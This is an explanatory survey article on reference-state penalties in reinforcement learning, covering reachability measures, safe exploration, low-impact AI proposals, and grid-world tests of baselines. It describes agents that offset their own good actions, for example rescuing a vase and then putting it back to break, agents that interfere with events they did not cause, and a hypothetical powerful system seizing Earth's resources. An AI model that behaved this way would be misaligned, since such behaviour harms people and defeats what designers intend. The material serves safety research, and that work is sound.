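# Reference-State Penalties in Reinforcement Learning and the Risk of Anchoring to Outdated States

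## What a penalty for leaving a reference state does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models (programs that produce text). A reference-state penalty is a term in the reward that subtracts points according to how far the agent's surroundings or behaviour have moved from a reference. The reference may be the state of a room when someone switched a robot on, or the behaviour of an earlier version of the same program.

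A penalty for leaving a reference state is meant to make an agent cautious. No designer can list everything the agent should leave alone, so the designer penalizes change in general and relies on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for changes the task needs. But the penalty also applies to good changes, including ones nobody has tried yet, and it keeps pulling the agent towards the reference state after that state has stopped being a good one.

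### The decision problem

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the standard model as a loop. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. For a cleaning robot, the state would include the positions of the robot and the furniture and whether the vase is whole. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process.

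Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, one point at every step forever is worth 100 points now. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. At first the agent has no information about the rewards or transitions, so it has to explore, which means trying actions with unknown results instead of repeating one already known to bring reward.

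### The penalty and its three parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the form that most later work on side effects shares. An agent that takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and lands in $s_{t+1}$ receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference state, $d$ is the deviation measure that turns the difference between the two states into a number, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A designer can choose the reference state, the deviation measure and the penalty strength separately, and any of them can go wrong on its own.

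The reference state can be the one in which the agent started, or the one the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing at all, or nothing in place of its last action. The last two are hypothetical, so using them also requires a way to predict what would have happened. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) includes a prediction model among the requirements of any such scheme, along with a default world and a measure of impact.

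The deviation measure determines which differences are penalized. Naiff and Goel point out that any action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, so raw physical distance is useless and the measure has to pick out the differences people care about.

The strength $\beta$ converts units of deviation into units of reward. If it is too small, the penalty changes nothing, and if it is too large, the agent stops doing its job. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe two ways to interpret $\beta$. In the Bayesian interpretation, the penalty encodes a prior belief about how the world should look, and $\beta$ is how firmly the designer holds that belief. In the other, $\beta$ is the penalty strength at which the agent would keep its deviation within some limit without being forced to. Neither interpretation gives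 a specific value. In practice, people start with a high $\beta$ and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

The penalty also applies at every step. Suppose the reference is fixed, and the agent makes one permanent change that the measure scores as 1. The agent loses $\beta$ now and at each later step, for a discounted total of $\beta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 25 points. So a penalty strength that looks mild can rule out almost any lasting change, depending on how long the agent runs.

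The same arithmetic explains the effect on exploration. Suppose the reference is at one end of a corridor and a prize of 10 points is at the other, ten paces away, and the deviation is the number of paces from the reference. Ignoring the discount, the penalties for the walk total $0.25 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 13.75$ points, so the agent earns more reward by staying at the reference. If the prize is 100 points, the agent would earn more by walking to it. But an agent that has never reached the far end has only received penalties, so it has learned that every pace outward loses points. Unless something else pushes it to explore, it may never reach the prize.

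### A penalty can be outbid

A hard constraint, unlike a penalty, rules out certain states regardless of their reward. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two using one agent that must get from A to B quickly, with a vase on the shortest path, and another that must make an omelette. With neither a constraint nor a penalty, both agents will do something irreversible. Requiring that the starting state always remain reachable protects the vase, but it also forbids the omelette, "no matter how high the reward for doing so". A modest penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette, because walking around the vase takes only a little longer, while the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

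This works only if the task reward is correct. If the designer mistakenly gives a large reward for something that requires breaking a vase, that reward will also outweigh the penalty.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints across deep learning. Their main complaint is that a fixed coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the penalty but doesn't guarantee any particular level of compliance. They needed seven full training runs to find a coefficient that gave 50% sparsity in a neural network (half the parameters at zero). They also argue that constraints make accountability easier, because raising a permitted level visibly relaxes the rule, whereas lowering $\beta$ has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

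In some problems, no value of $\beta$ works. One of their examples asks for the $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ equals the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + \beta \sin x$ instead. If $\beta$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $\beta$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is far more cautious than the limit requires. At $\beta = 1$ the two endpoints tie. No $\beta$ gives $\pi/6$, because the penalised function is concave on this interval and so reaches its minimum only at an endpoint. This is an exact case of the jump from useless to unsafe that Lindner and colleagues describe.

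The Lagrangian method is a compromise in which the designer sets a limit and the algorithm adjusts $\beta$ during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is well below. This removes much of the guesswork, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit before $\beta$ settles. According to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), the method often violates its constraints during training because the current $\beta$ may permit an unsafe policy. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that the agent learns too slowly if $\beta$ starts too large.

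Ramirez and colleagues argue against using penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements, but they accept penalties for softer preferences, and "Don't disturb things unnecessarily" is closer to a soft preference. Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but the side-effects problem arises because the designer doesn't know everything the agent should avoid.

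### What an outdated reference costs

Control engineers have penalised deviation in this way for decades. The linear–quadratic regulator, a textbook method for controlling aircraft and chemical reactors, minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from desired values, called set-points, with weights chosen by the engineer. The squared penalty is simple enough that a one-dimensional example can show what happens when the reference differs from the best point.

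Let the agent choose a single number $x$. The task reward is highest at $x^*$ and falls off with the square of the distance. The reference sits at $x_{\text{ref}}$. The agent maximises

$$-(x - x^*)^2 - \beta (x - x_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(x - x^*) + \beta(x - x_{\text{ref}}) = 0$, so the agent settles at

$$x = \frac{x^* + \beta x_{\text{ref}}}{1 + \beta},$$

a weighted average of the best point and the reference. It falls short of $x^*$ by a fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the whole gap, and the task reward it gives up is the square of that shortfall:

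$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\right)^2 (x^* - x_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the agent stops short of the best point by one fifth of that point's distance from the reference. If the reference is at 0 and the best point is at 2, the agent settles at 1.6 and loses 0.16, a small sacrifice for caution. If the world then changes and the best point moves to 10, the agent settles at 8 and loses 4, with the same reward function and the same $\beta$. The best point is now five times as far from the reference, and the loss is 25 times as large.

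We can get the loss back down to 0.16 either by moving the reference to 8 or by leaving it at 0 and cutting $\beta$ to about 0.04. Cutting $\beta$ also removes most of the protection against everything else the penalty was meant to prevent.

A constraint would have done far worse here. A rule that $x$ may be at most 1.6 from the reference gives the same result as the penalty while the best point is at 2. When the best point moves to 10, the constrained agent stays at 1.6 and loses 70.56. The penalty lets the agent move farther from the reference when there is more reward to gain, which limits the loss from an outdated reference. It also lets the agent move farther when a distant point is attractive only because the reward is wrong.

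The deviation measure also affects how fast the loss grows. If the penalty uses plain distance instead of squared distance, with the same $\beta$, the agent stops 0.125 short of the best point in both cases, for a loss of about 0.016 in each. (If the best point is within 0.125 of the reference, the agent does not move.) In general, for a single choice like this one, the agent never gives up more task reward than $\beta$ times the deviation at the best point, because if it were giving up more, it would do better to move there and accept the penalty. The loss is therefore bounded if the deviation measure is bounded, which squared distance is not.

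Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, studied a version of this problem in chemical plants. These plants typically have two control layers. The upper layer calculates set-points, perhaps once an hour or once a day, and the lower layer continuously holds the plant to them. When the feed or the weather changes between calculations, the optimum moves but the set-points stay the same. Skogestad calls the resulting gap the setpoint error. Close to an unconstrained optimum the cost curve is flat, so the first-order term drops out and the loss grows with the square of the error in the plant's inputs, much as in the formula above. Holding a plant exactly at its set-points corresponds to letting $\beta$ go to infinity.

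He wanted to know which quantity to hold constant, and a toy example in the paper shows why the choice matters. The loss is $(u - d)^2$, where the operator sets $u$ and the disturbance $d$ is normally 0 but may stray by up to 1. Holding $u$ at 0 gives a loss of $d^2$. Holding $10u - 5d$ at 0 makes $u$ move half as far as the disturbance, which cuts the loss to a quarter. Holding $0.1(u - d)$ at 0 is right for every disturbance, so that set-point never goes out of date. But this quantity is so insensitive that an error of one unit in holding it puts $u$ off by ten, for a loss of 100. The choice of what to measure therefore partly determines how quickly a reference goes out of date, but a measure whose set-point stays correct can still be a bad choice for other reasons.

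Process control still has this problem. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes*, attribute economic losses to the long waits for a plant to settle before the upper layer can recalculate. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in one simulated reactor. They calculated the best cooling-jacket temperature for a feed at 65.4 °C, then held the jacket at that temperature while the feed fluctuated around 66 °C with a standard deviation of nearly 3 degrees. The average reward per step was −3.23, compared with −0.84 for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The set-point was nearly right for the average feed, so most of the lost reward presumably came from the fluctuations. The better controller also held a learned combination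 of valve opening and temperatures constant, so the result supports choosing the right quantity to hold at least as much as it supports frequent updating.

### Stale references and misleading ones

In all these cases the reference was once right. The set-point suited the feed that the engineers had planned for, and then conditions changed. A reference is stale if it was right when chosen but no longer is, because the world, the task or the agent has changed. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent that measures change from its starting state gains an incentive to undo the changes that other people and natural processes keep making to the world.

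A misleading reference is wrong from the start, either because the reference itself was never safe or because distance from it never separated safe behaviour from unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give an example of each. If the reference for a car on a motorway is what would happen if the controls did nothing, the reference state is a crash. If a system that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, the penalty is larger for a ton of oxygen than for half a ton of poison. A high $\beta$ makes the plant shut down, while a lower one lets it run but may lead it to use the reaction with the toxic waste. Neither changing $\beta$ nor updating the reference fixes this, because the fault is in what the penalty measures.

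The distinction matters when a designer tries to repair the reference. Updating a stale reference works, as in the move from 0 to 8 above, if somebody notices the change and knows where the new reference should go. Updating a misleading one only gives the agent a more recent version of the wrong standard. The two can look alike from the outside, because either can make the agent hold back from something good or drift into something bad. A useful way to tell them apart is to check whether the penalty ever worked as intended.

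### States of the world and ways of behaving

The reference can also be a policy instead of a state of the world. The penalty then grows with the difference between the probabilities that the agent and the reference policy assign to the possible actions. For language models, the usual measure of this difference is the KL divergence, and the reference is often the model as it was before the current round of training.

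The first kind of penalty penalises changes to the world and the second penalises changes in behaviour, so the two can disagree. If a cleaning robot that has always gone round the room clockwise starts going anticlockwise, the room ends up just as clean and nothing breaks, so a penalty on the final state of the room is zero, but a penalty on behaviour is large. If the robot keeps to its old route on a day when somebody has left a vase in the way, it breaks the vase without changing its behaviour, so the penalty on behaviour is zero but the penalty on the state of the room is not.

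A policy reference therefore keeps an agent safe only to the extent that the old behaviour is safe in the situations the agent now meets. The reference can also become outdated even if the environment does not change, because training is supposed to improve on the starting policy. The more training succeeds, the further the best available behaviour is from the reference.

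## Returning to the starting state as a test of safety, 2012–2017

The simplest reference state is the one in which the agent started. Under one early test, an action was safe if the agent could still return to that state afterward. Moving a chair passes this test because a robot can put the chair back, but smashing a vase fails because the robot can't undo the damage. An agent can go far from its starting state and still pass, as long as it can return.

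### Measuring the way back

Krakovna and colleagues later put the idea in a general form. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The expectation averages over chance, and the maximum picks the best policy for making the trip. If $y$ is two certain steps away and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the reachability is 0.81. If the agent can never get to $y$, it is 0. The unreachability penalty is $1 - R$, measured from the agent's current state to the reference state.

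With $\gamma_r = 1$, $R$ is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$. The agent then incurs no penalty for a change it can certainly reverse, however long that would take. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, it incurs a small penalty even for reversible changes.

This discourages exploration much less than a penalty on distance does. In the corridor example, the agent lost 13.75 points on the way to the prize when the penalty was on the number of paces. With the same $\beta$ and a penalty on unreachability, it loses about 0.13 points if $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and nothing if $\gamma_r = 1$. But if a door locks behind the agent halfway down the corridor, $R$ drops to 0, and the agent loses the full $\beta$ at every step from then on.

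### Exploring only where a return is likely

The early methods constrained the agent to remain able to return to its starting state, instead of penalizing it for losing that ability. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) addressed a flaw in the exploration algorithms of the time. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition the agent doesn't yet know well, which sends the agent wherever it hasn't been. The proof that such algorithms explore efficiently assumes ergodicity, meaning that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a helicopter can't fly back after a crash, and a skier in a valley can't get back up without a lift.

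Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted the agent to policies that preserve a way back. Suppose the agent is exploring from a home state $s_0$ and somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. Its exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\right] \geq \delta.$$

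The expectation averages over where the agent might be when it is recalled and over the versions of the world it considers possible. The designer chooses $\delta$, because requiring complete certainty would rule out nearly everything.

The same return policy has to work in every possible version of the world. If the way back runs through an upper passage in one version and a lower passage in the other, the agent doesn't know which to take, so going out isn't safe even though a return route exists in both. Averaging the versions into a single map is also a mistake. If a slope is climbable in half of the possible worlds and impossible to climb in the rest, each attempt succeeds half the time on the average map. An agent that keeps trying is sure to get up the slope on that map, but in reality it has an even chance of being stuck for good.

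Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter requirement that a computer can check. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy on the average map, subtracting value wherever the agent is unsure what its actions will do. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the most bonus while keeping the estimated chance of return above $\delta$. Any policy that meets this requirement is safe, but the requirement also rules out some safe policies. In one example, the algorithm estimated a 0.4 chance of being trapped when the real chance was 0.2.

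They tested the method on a simulated rover, using a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured success by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, or entropy, had fallen after 15,000 steps.

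| Required chance of return ($\delta$) | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so a safety requirement can help exploration where traps are common. But a rover that used the average map with $\delta = 0.98$ did equally badly. Each increase in $\delta$ beyond 0.70 made the rover more cautious but greatly reduced what it learned, and at $\delta = 1$ safe exploration was impossible. These results come from a single stretch of terrain, and the best $\delta$ would presumably differ on flatter ground.

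The algorithm also moves its reference state, because it replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home state. With $\delta = 1$, a guaranteed return to each previous position would also guarantee a return to the start. With a lower $\delta$, small risks can accumulate over thousands of steps, so 0.98 isn't the probability of getting home from the whole expedition.

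Later work reduced the computation needed. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an algorithm that starts from a set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, with similar guarantees about being able to return. It applies to finite worlds where actions have predictable results.

### Learning to undo the task

A robot that learns by trial and error needs many attempts, and somebody usually has to return everything to its starting state between them. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained the robot to do this itself. Their agent alternates between a forward policy, trained on the ordinary task reward, and a reset policy, rewarded for reaching states that are likely at the start of an attempt. For a walking robot, the reset reward is high when the robot is standing upright.

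The reset policy can also block the forward policy's actions. During training, it learns to estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the reset reward it could collect after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program checks this estimate before each forward action. If it is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the program cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ estimates the probability that the reset will succeed, so the rule in effect sets a minimum on a learned version of reachability.

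Reachability assumes the best possible policy, but the learned $Q_{\text{reset}}$ reflects what the reset policy can do so far. Early in training, the agent may treat a state as irreversible only because it hasn't learned the way back. As the reset policy improves, the agent is allowed into more states. $Q_{\text{reset}}$ can also be too high in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained an ensemble of value estimates, usually 20, and by default had the agent abort if any of them fell below the threshold. When they used a single estimate on one task, the agent failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

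"Leave No Trace" (2017) reports experiments on five simulated tasks. In two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, the agent can undo anything it does. In a third, it can push a puck out of its own reach. In the last two, which give the agent different bodies, it can run off a cliff. The agent was compared with one that gets a manual reset after every attempt.

On the puck task, the new method learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. With the cheetah-shaped runner on the cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and finished with a substantially higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. Letting the reset policy try again before requesting a manual reset reduced the number further. On the puck task, one attempt cut manual resets by 64%, and allowing four cut the remainder by a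 further factor of 2.5 while lowering the reward by less than a quarter. For the cheetah, extra attempts nearly eliminated manual resets without changing the reward. These figures are medians over only those of the five random seeds that solved each task, so failed runs don't lower the method's results. In most experiments, all five seeds succeeded.

Returning to the start can also improve learning when nothing dangerous is nearby. In the ball-in-cup task, an agent that never reset kept the ball in the cup after catching it, because that earned the maximum reward, so it never learned to catch the ball from below. The agent with a reset policy kept dropping the ball and practising again. In the peg-insertion task, Eysenbach and colleagues trained the reset policy to insert the peg. The forward policy pulled the peg out until an abort stopped it, and as insertion improved, the aborts happened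 further from the hole. Insertion therefore became gradually harder to practise, and the agent solved the task, while an agent that always started with the peg outside the hole never did.

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) extends this idea by choosing the state the agent returns to based on what it can already do, so the starting state becomes a reference that changes as the agent learns. On simulated robot tasks, the method needed about a thousandth as many interventions as ordinary training, which resets after each attempt.

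### Irreversible steps that a task needs

These rules let the agent explore freely wherever it has a way back. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost any manoeuvre because it has time to recover. The rules forbid everything else, including the bottom of the cliff but also any job that can't be undone.

Eysenbach and colleagues assume that some policy can get back to the start from at least one of the states with the maximum reward. Pushing a puck to a target meets this assumption, but making an omelette doesn't. Once the reset policy has learned that it can't make a broken egg whole, the program cancels the action that would crack the first one. Raising the reward for the omelette doesn't change this, because the program decides whether to cancel an action using only the reset policy's estimate of whether it can return to the start.

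The unreachability penalty allows the omelette if the reward is large enough. But as with the prize in the corridor, an agent that is still learning only loses points until it finishes its first omelette. A constrained agent has even less chance to learn how much reward an omelette brings, because an abort stops it before it can finish one.

The right level of caution depends on the task. In a small grid world, raising the threshold $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. When Eysenbach and colleagues raised the threshold further in a grid world, agents that aborted based on the ensemble's average or lowest estimate explored too little to solve the task. Only an agent that aborted when every estimate was too low explored efficiently. On the continuous tasks, the choice among these rules made little difference.

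No threshold setting prevents the first accident, because the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that their method treats every manual reset as equally bad, even though a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach.

### Comparing the world with one without the agent

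The work on exploration was mainly about keeping the agent from getting stuck. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) were also concerned about damage to the agent's surroundings, such as a vase in a cleaning robot's way. They argue that side effects are bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. This is also the main reason to expect that a reference state is worth staying near, but it is a weak reason wherever people are unhappy with the present state.

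"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests an impact regularizer, which would penalize an agent for changing the environment or give it a limited budget of change. The version the paper calls "very naive" penalizes $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the present state and the initial one. This penalty would also make the agent resist changes that it didn't cause, which later work calls interference.

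Amodei and colleagues instead propose comparing the future under the agent's policy with the future under a passive policy, such as standing still. Changes that would have happened anyway appear in both futures and cancel out. But standing still isn't always passive, since a robot carrying a heavy box can do harm by suddenly stopping. In such cases they would compare the agent with a policy already known to be safe, even if that policy does the task poorly. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description includes the angle of its blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on.

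The philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked out a comparison of this kind in more detail. Armstrong had asked for help with the problem in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider a system so powerful that even a harmless goal like making paperclips could lead it to take over the Earth's resources. They give the system the objective $U = u - \beta d$, where $u$ is the value of doing the task and $d$ is the impact. They cap $u$ at a level the system can nearly reach without much difficulty, so that no enormous gain can outweigh an enormous impact.

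Their reference is a world in which the system never turned on. To make this a real possibility that the system can reason about, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The impact is the difference between the system's predictions given $X$ and given $\neg X$.

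Taken literally, that difference is always at its maximum, because any exact description of a world containing the running system has zero probability given $\neg X$. For the same reason, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions can be infinite, however carefully the system behaves.

So Armstrong and Levinstein compare only coarse features. They choose a large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these count as the same. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one measure of impact is

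$$d = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

Using coarse features removes irrelevant differences between atoms, and using probabilities keeps the penalty small for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the system makes breakfast for an undecided voter, who then swings a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The effect is large, but if the system couldn't have predicted it, its forecast for the election is about the same either way, so it receives almost no penalty.

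The variables must be numerous and varied because nobody knows in advance what a dangerous plan would look like. Armstrong and Levinstein speak of millions or billions of them, and hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some. They aren't trying to list what people value. Nobody needs to measure the variables, because the system only has to estimate how its own activity would change their probabilities. The designer must leave out anything tied directly to whether the system is running, such as its own electricity use.

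The formula has a weakness that gets worse as the number of variables grows. Suppose a billion combinations of values are equally likely without the system, and a billion entirely different ones are equally likely with it. No single combination changes in probability by more than one in a billion, so $d$ is almost zero even though none of the original combinations remain possible. Adding up the differences over all combinations would detect this change. Armstrong and Levinstein present the maximum as one of several options. Another is to take a large set of possible goals and check that the system's activity makes little difference to how well any of them is achieved. Naiff and Goel, reviewing the field in 2023, still called a formal definition of low impact elusive.

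Even with a good measure of impact, there might be no useful value of $\beta$. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that the system had acted, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI. The system would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

Some tasks require a large impact. A low-impact system won't help deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because deflecting it would greatly change the world's future. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two systems, one to calculate a laser's horizontal aim and the other its vertical aim. Each measures its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss anyway, so supplying one correct number has little impact. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither system can find out that the other is running, which rules out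 robots that move around and see each other.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed these designs without running experiments. Amodei and colleagues ran no experiments either, but they proposed a simple one in which an agent moves a block through a room of vases it hasn't been told to avoid. The vases are in new places each time.

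## Interference and offsetting in tests of three baselines, 2018–2019

Armstrong and Levinstein changed both the reference state and the deviation measure that earlier methods had used. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that either reference state can be combined with either measure, so a failure may come from only one of them. The first version of their paper, *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, appeared in 2018. The 2019 revision added a third reference state and tested the combinations in small simulated worlds.

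The tests checked in particular for interference, in which the agent resists changes it didn't cause, and offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions to move back towards the reference state. Krakovna (2019), in *Measuring side effects*, asked for a measure that causes neither, applies to any task, and gives a higher penalty for more disruption.

### Three baselines

In the side-effects literature, "baseline" means the reference state. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$, and let $s_t^{(i)}$ be the state the world would be in at step $t$ if the agent had acted as usual up to step $i$ and done nothing since.

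| Baseline | Reference at step $t$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$ | The world now, had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The world now, had the agent skipped its last action |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and described the assumptions behind each baseline. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world is well arranged at the outset. A designer who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will turn out well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people and other processes that keep responding to what the agent does.

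The starting state is also the easiest baseline to obtain, because the designer only has to record it. The other two require simulation, although Krakovna and colleagues think this may not require a full causal model.

### How the tests worked

Each world was a small grid in which the agent moved one square at a time. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates an entry after each step. Training lasted 10,000 episodes, or attempts. The agent chose all its actions at random at first, then gradually fewer of them over the first 9,000 episodes. For the last 1,000, it always took the action with the highest estimated value. Krakovna and colleagues repeated each run with 20 random seeds.

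Each world also had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well the agent did what the designer really wanted. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour, and 0 meant the behaviour the world was built to expose, such as breaking the vase.

For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of the penalty strength $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. A score of 0 is strong evidence against a penalty, because none of the eight strengths did better. A score near 1 is weaker evidence in its favour, because it shows that a good $\beta$ exists, but a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to find it with.

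The training schedule also avoided the exploration problem from the corridor example. Whatever the penalty, the agent moved largely at random for thousands of episodes, in worlds small enough for it to reach the goal by chance. The scores therefore show which behaviour a penalty favours once the agent knows its surroundings, but not how much the penalty would slow down an agent that doesn't know them yet.

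### The sushi belt

In the first belt world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, who eats it when it arrives. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which earns it 50 points and ends the episode. It loses no points for moving, and what happens to the sushi does not affect its task reward.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state, when the dish is whole. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any of the many states with a whole dish that it could have reached from the start. A penalty on lost reachability therefore applies from then on, even though the agent never touched the dish. The agent can avoid this penalty by pushing the dish off the belt before it gets to the diner.

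Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability, a measure of how many states the agent has lost access to, scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. The reference became outdated within a few steps, though nothing was wrong with the agent or the task. Turner and colleagues make the same criticism using the example of a clock, whose moving hands take the world further from its starting state throughout the day.

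The inaction baseline solves this problem. The diner also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, so the agent is not penalized for the loss. Every penalty produced a near-perfect score with this baseline and with the stepwise baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the dish alone but had no incentive to do so.

The starting-state baseline did pass this test with one measure, unreachability, which measures only whether the agent can get back to the reference state. It passed only because the agent can't restore the starting state in this world whatever it does. The penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 from early on, whether or not the agent saves the sushi, and the agent behaves much as if there were no penalty. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the grid, because an agent that pushes the dish off the belt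 still can't return both the dish to the start of the belt and itself to where it began.

The first round of tests had the opposite result. According to an account from the Future of Life Institute, an agent with a penalty for losing reversibility took the sushi off the belt, even though it got no reward for doing so. Details of the test environment may explain the change, which is a reason not to treat the later pass as evidence for the starting-state baseline.

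### The vase belt

The second belt carries a vase, which will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent earns 50 points for doing so, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scores a near-perfect 0.98.

With the inaction baseline, the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back to break. The reference is the world in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke, so after the rescue, the actual world differs from it because the vase is intact.

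The penalty for this difference can be very small. Suppose the agent would need four steps to bring about the broken-vase state, and reachability has a discount factor of 0.99. The reachability of the reference is then $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$, and the unreachability penalty is about $0.04\beta$ per step. But a large task reward can outweigh a penalty only while the agent still has to earn it. Here the agent already has its 50 points and can put the vase back without losing any of them. Even a very small penalty therefore makes it destroy the vase, so lowering $\beta$ doesn't help. Both unreachability and relative reachability scored 0 in this test when they used a discount.

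Without discounting, the unreachability measure avoided offsetting. The agent can always reach the broken-vase state eventually, so the reference counts as fully reachable and there is no penalty to offset. Undiscounted relative reachability also avoided offsetting when it counted only losses of reachability. When it counted gains as well, it penalized the rescue itself, because more states are reachable with a whole vase than with a broken one, and the agent put the vase back.

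A plain distance between states has the same defect in a stronger form. In the 2018 version, Krakovna and colleagues tested a simplification of Armstrong and Levinstein's approach, which added up the differences in the positions of the agent and the object. Let $A$ be an irreversible event, $S^A$ the state after it happens and $S^{\neg A}$ the state if it doesn't. An agent that causes $A$ receives the penalty $d(S^A; S^{\neg A})$, and an agent that prevents $A$ receives $d(S^{\neg A}; S^A)$. A distance is the same in both directions, so the agent is penalized as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. The agent with this penalty also put the vase back.

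The inaction baseline is misleading in this world because the agent's task is to prevent what would happen by default, so the baseline includes the damage that the agent was supposed to prevent. The baseline isn't outdated, since the simulation updates it at every step.

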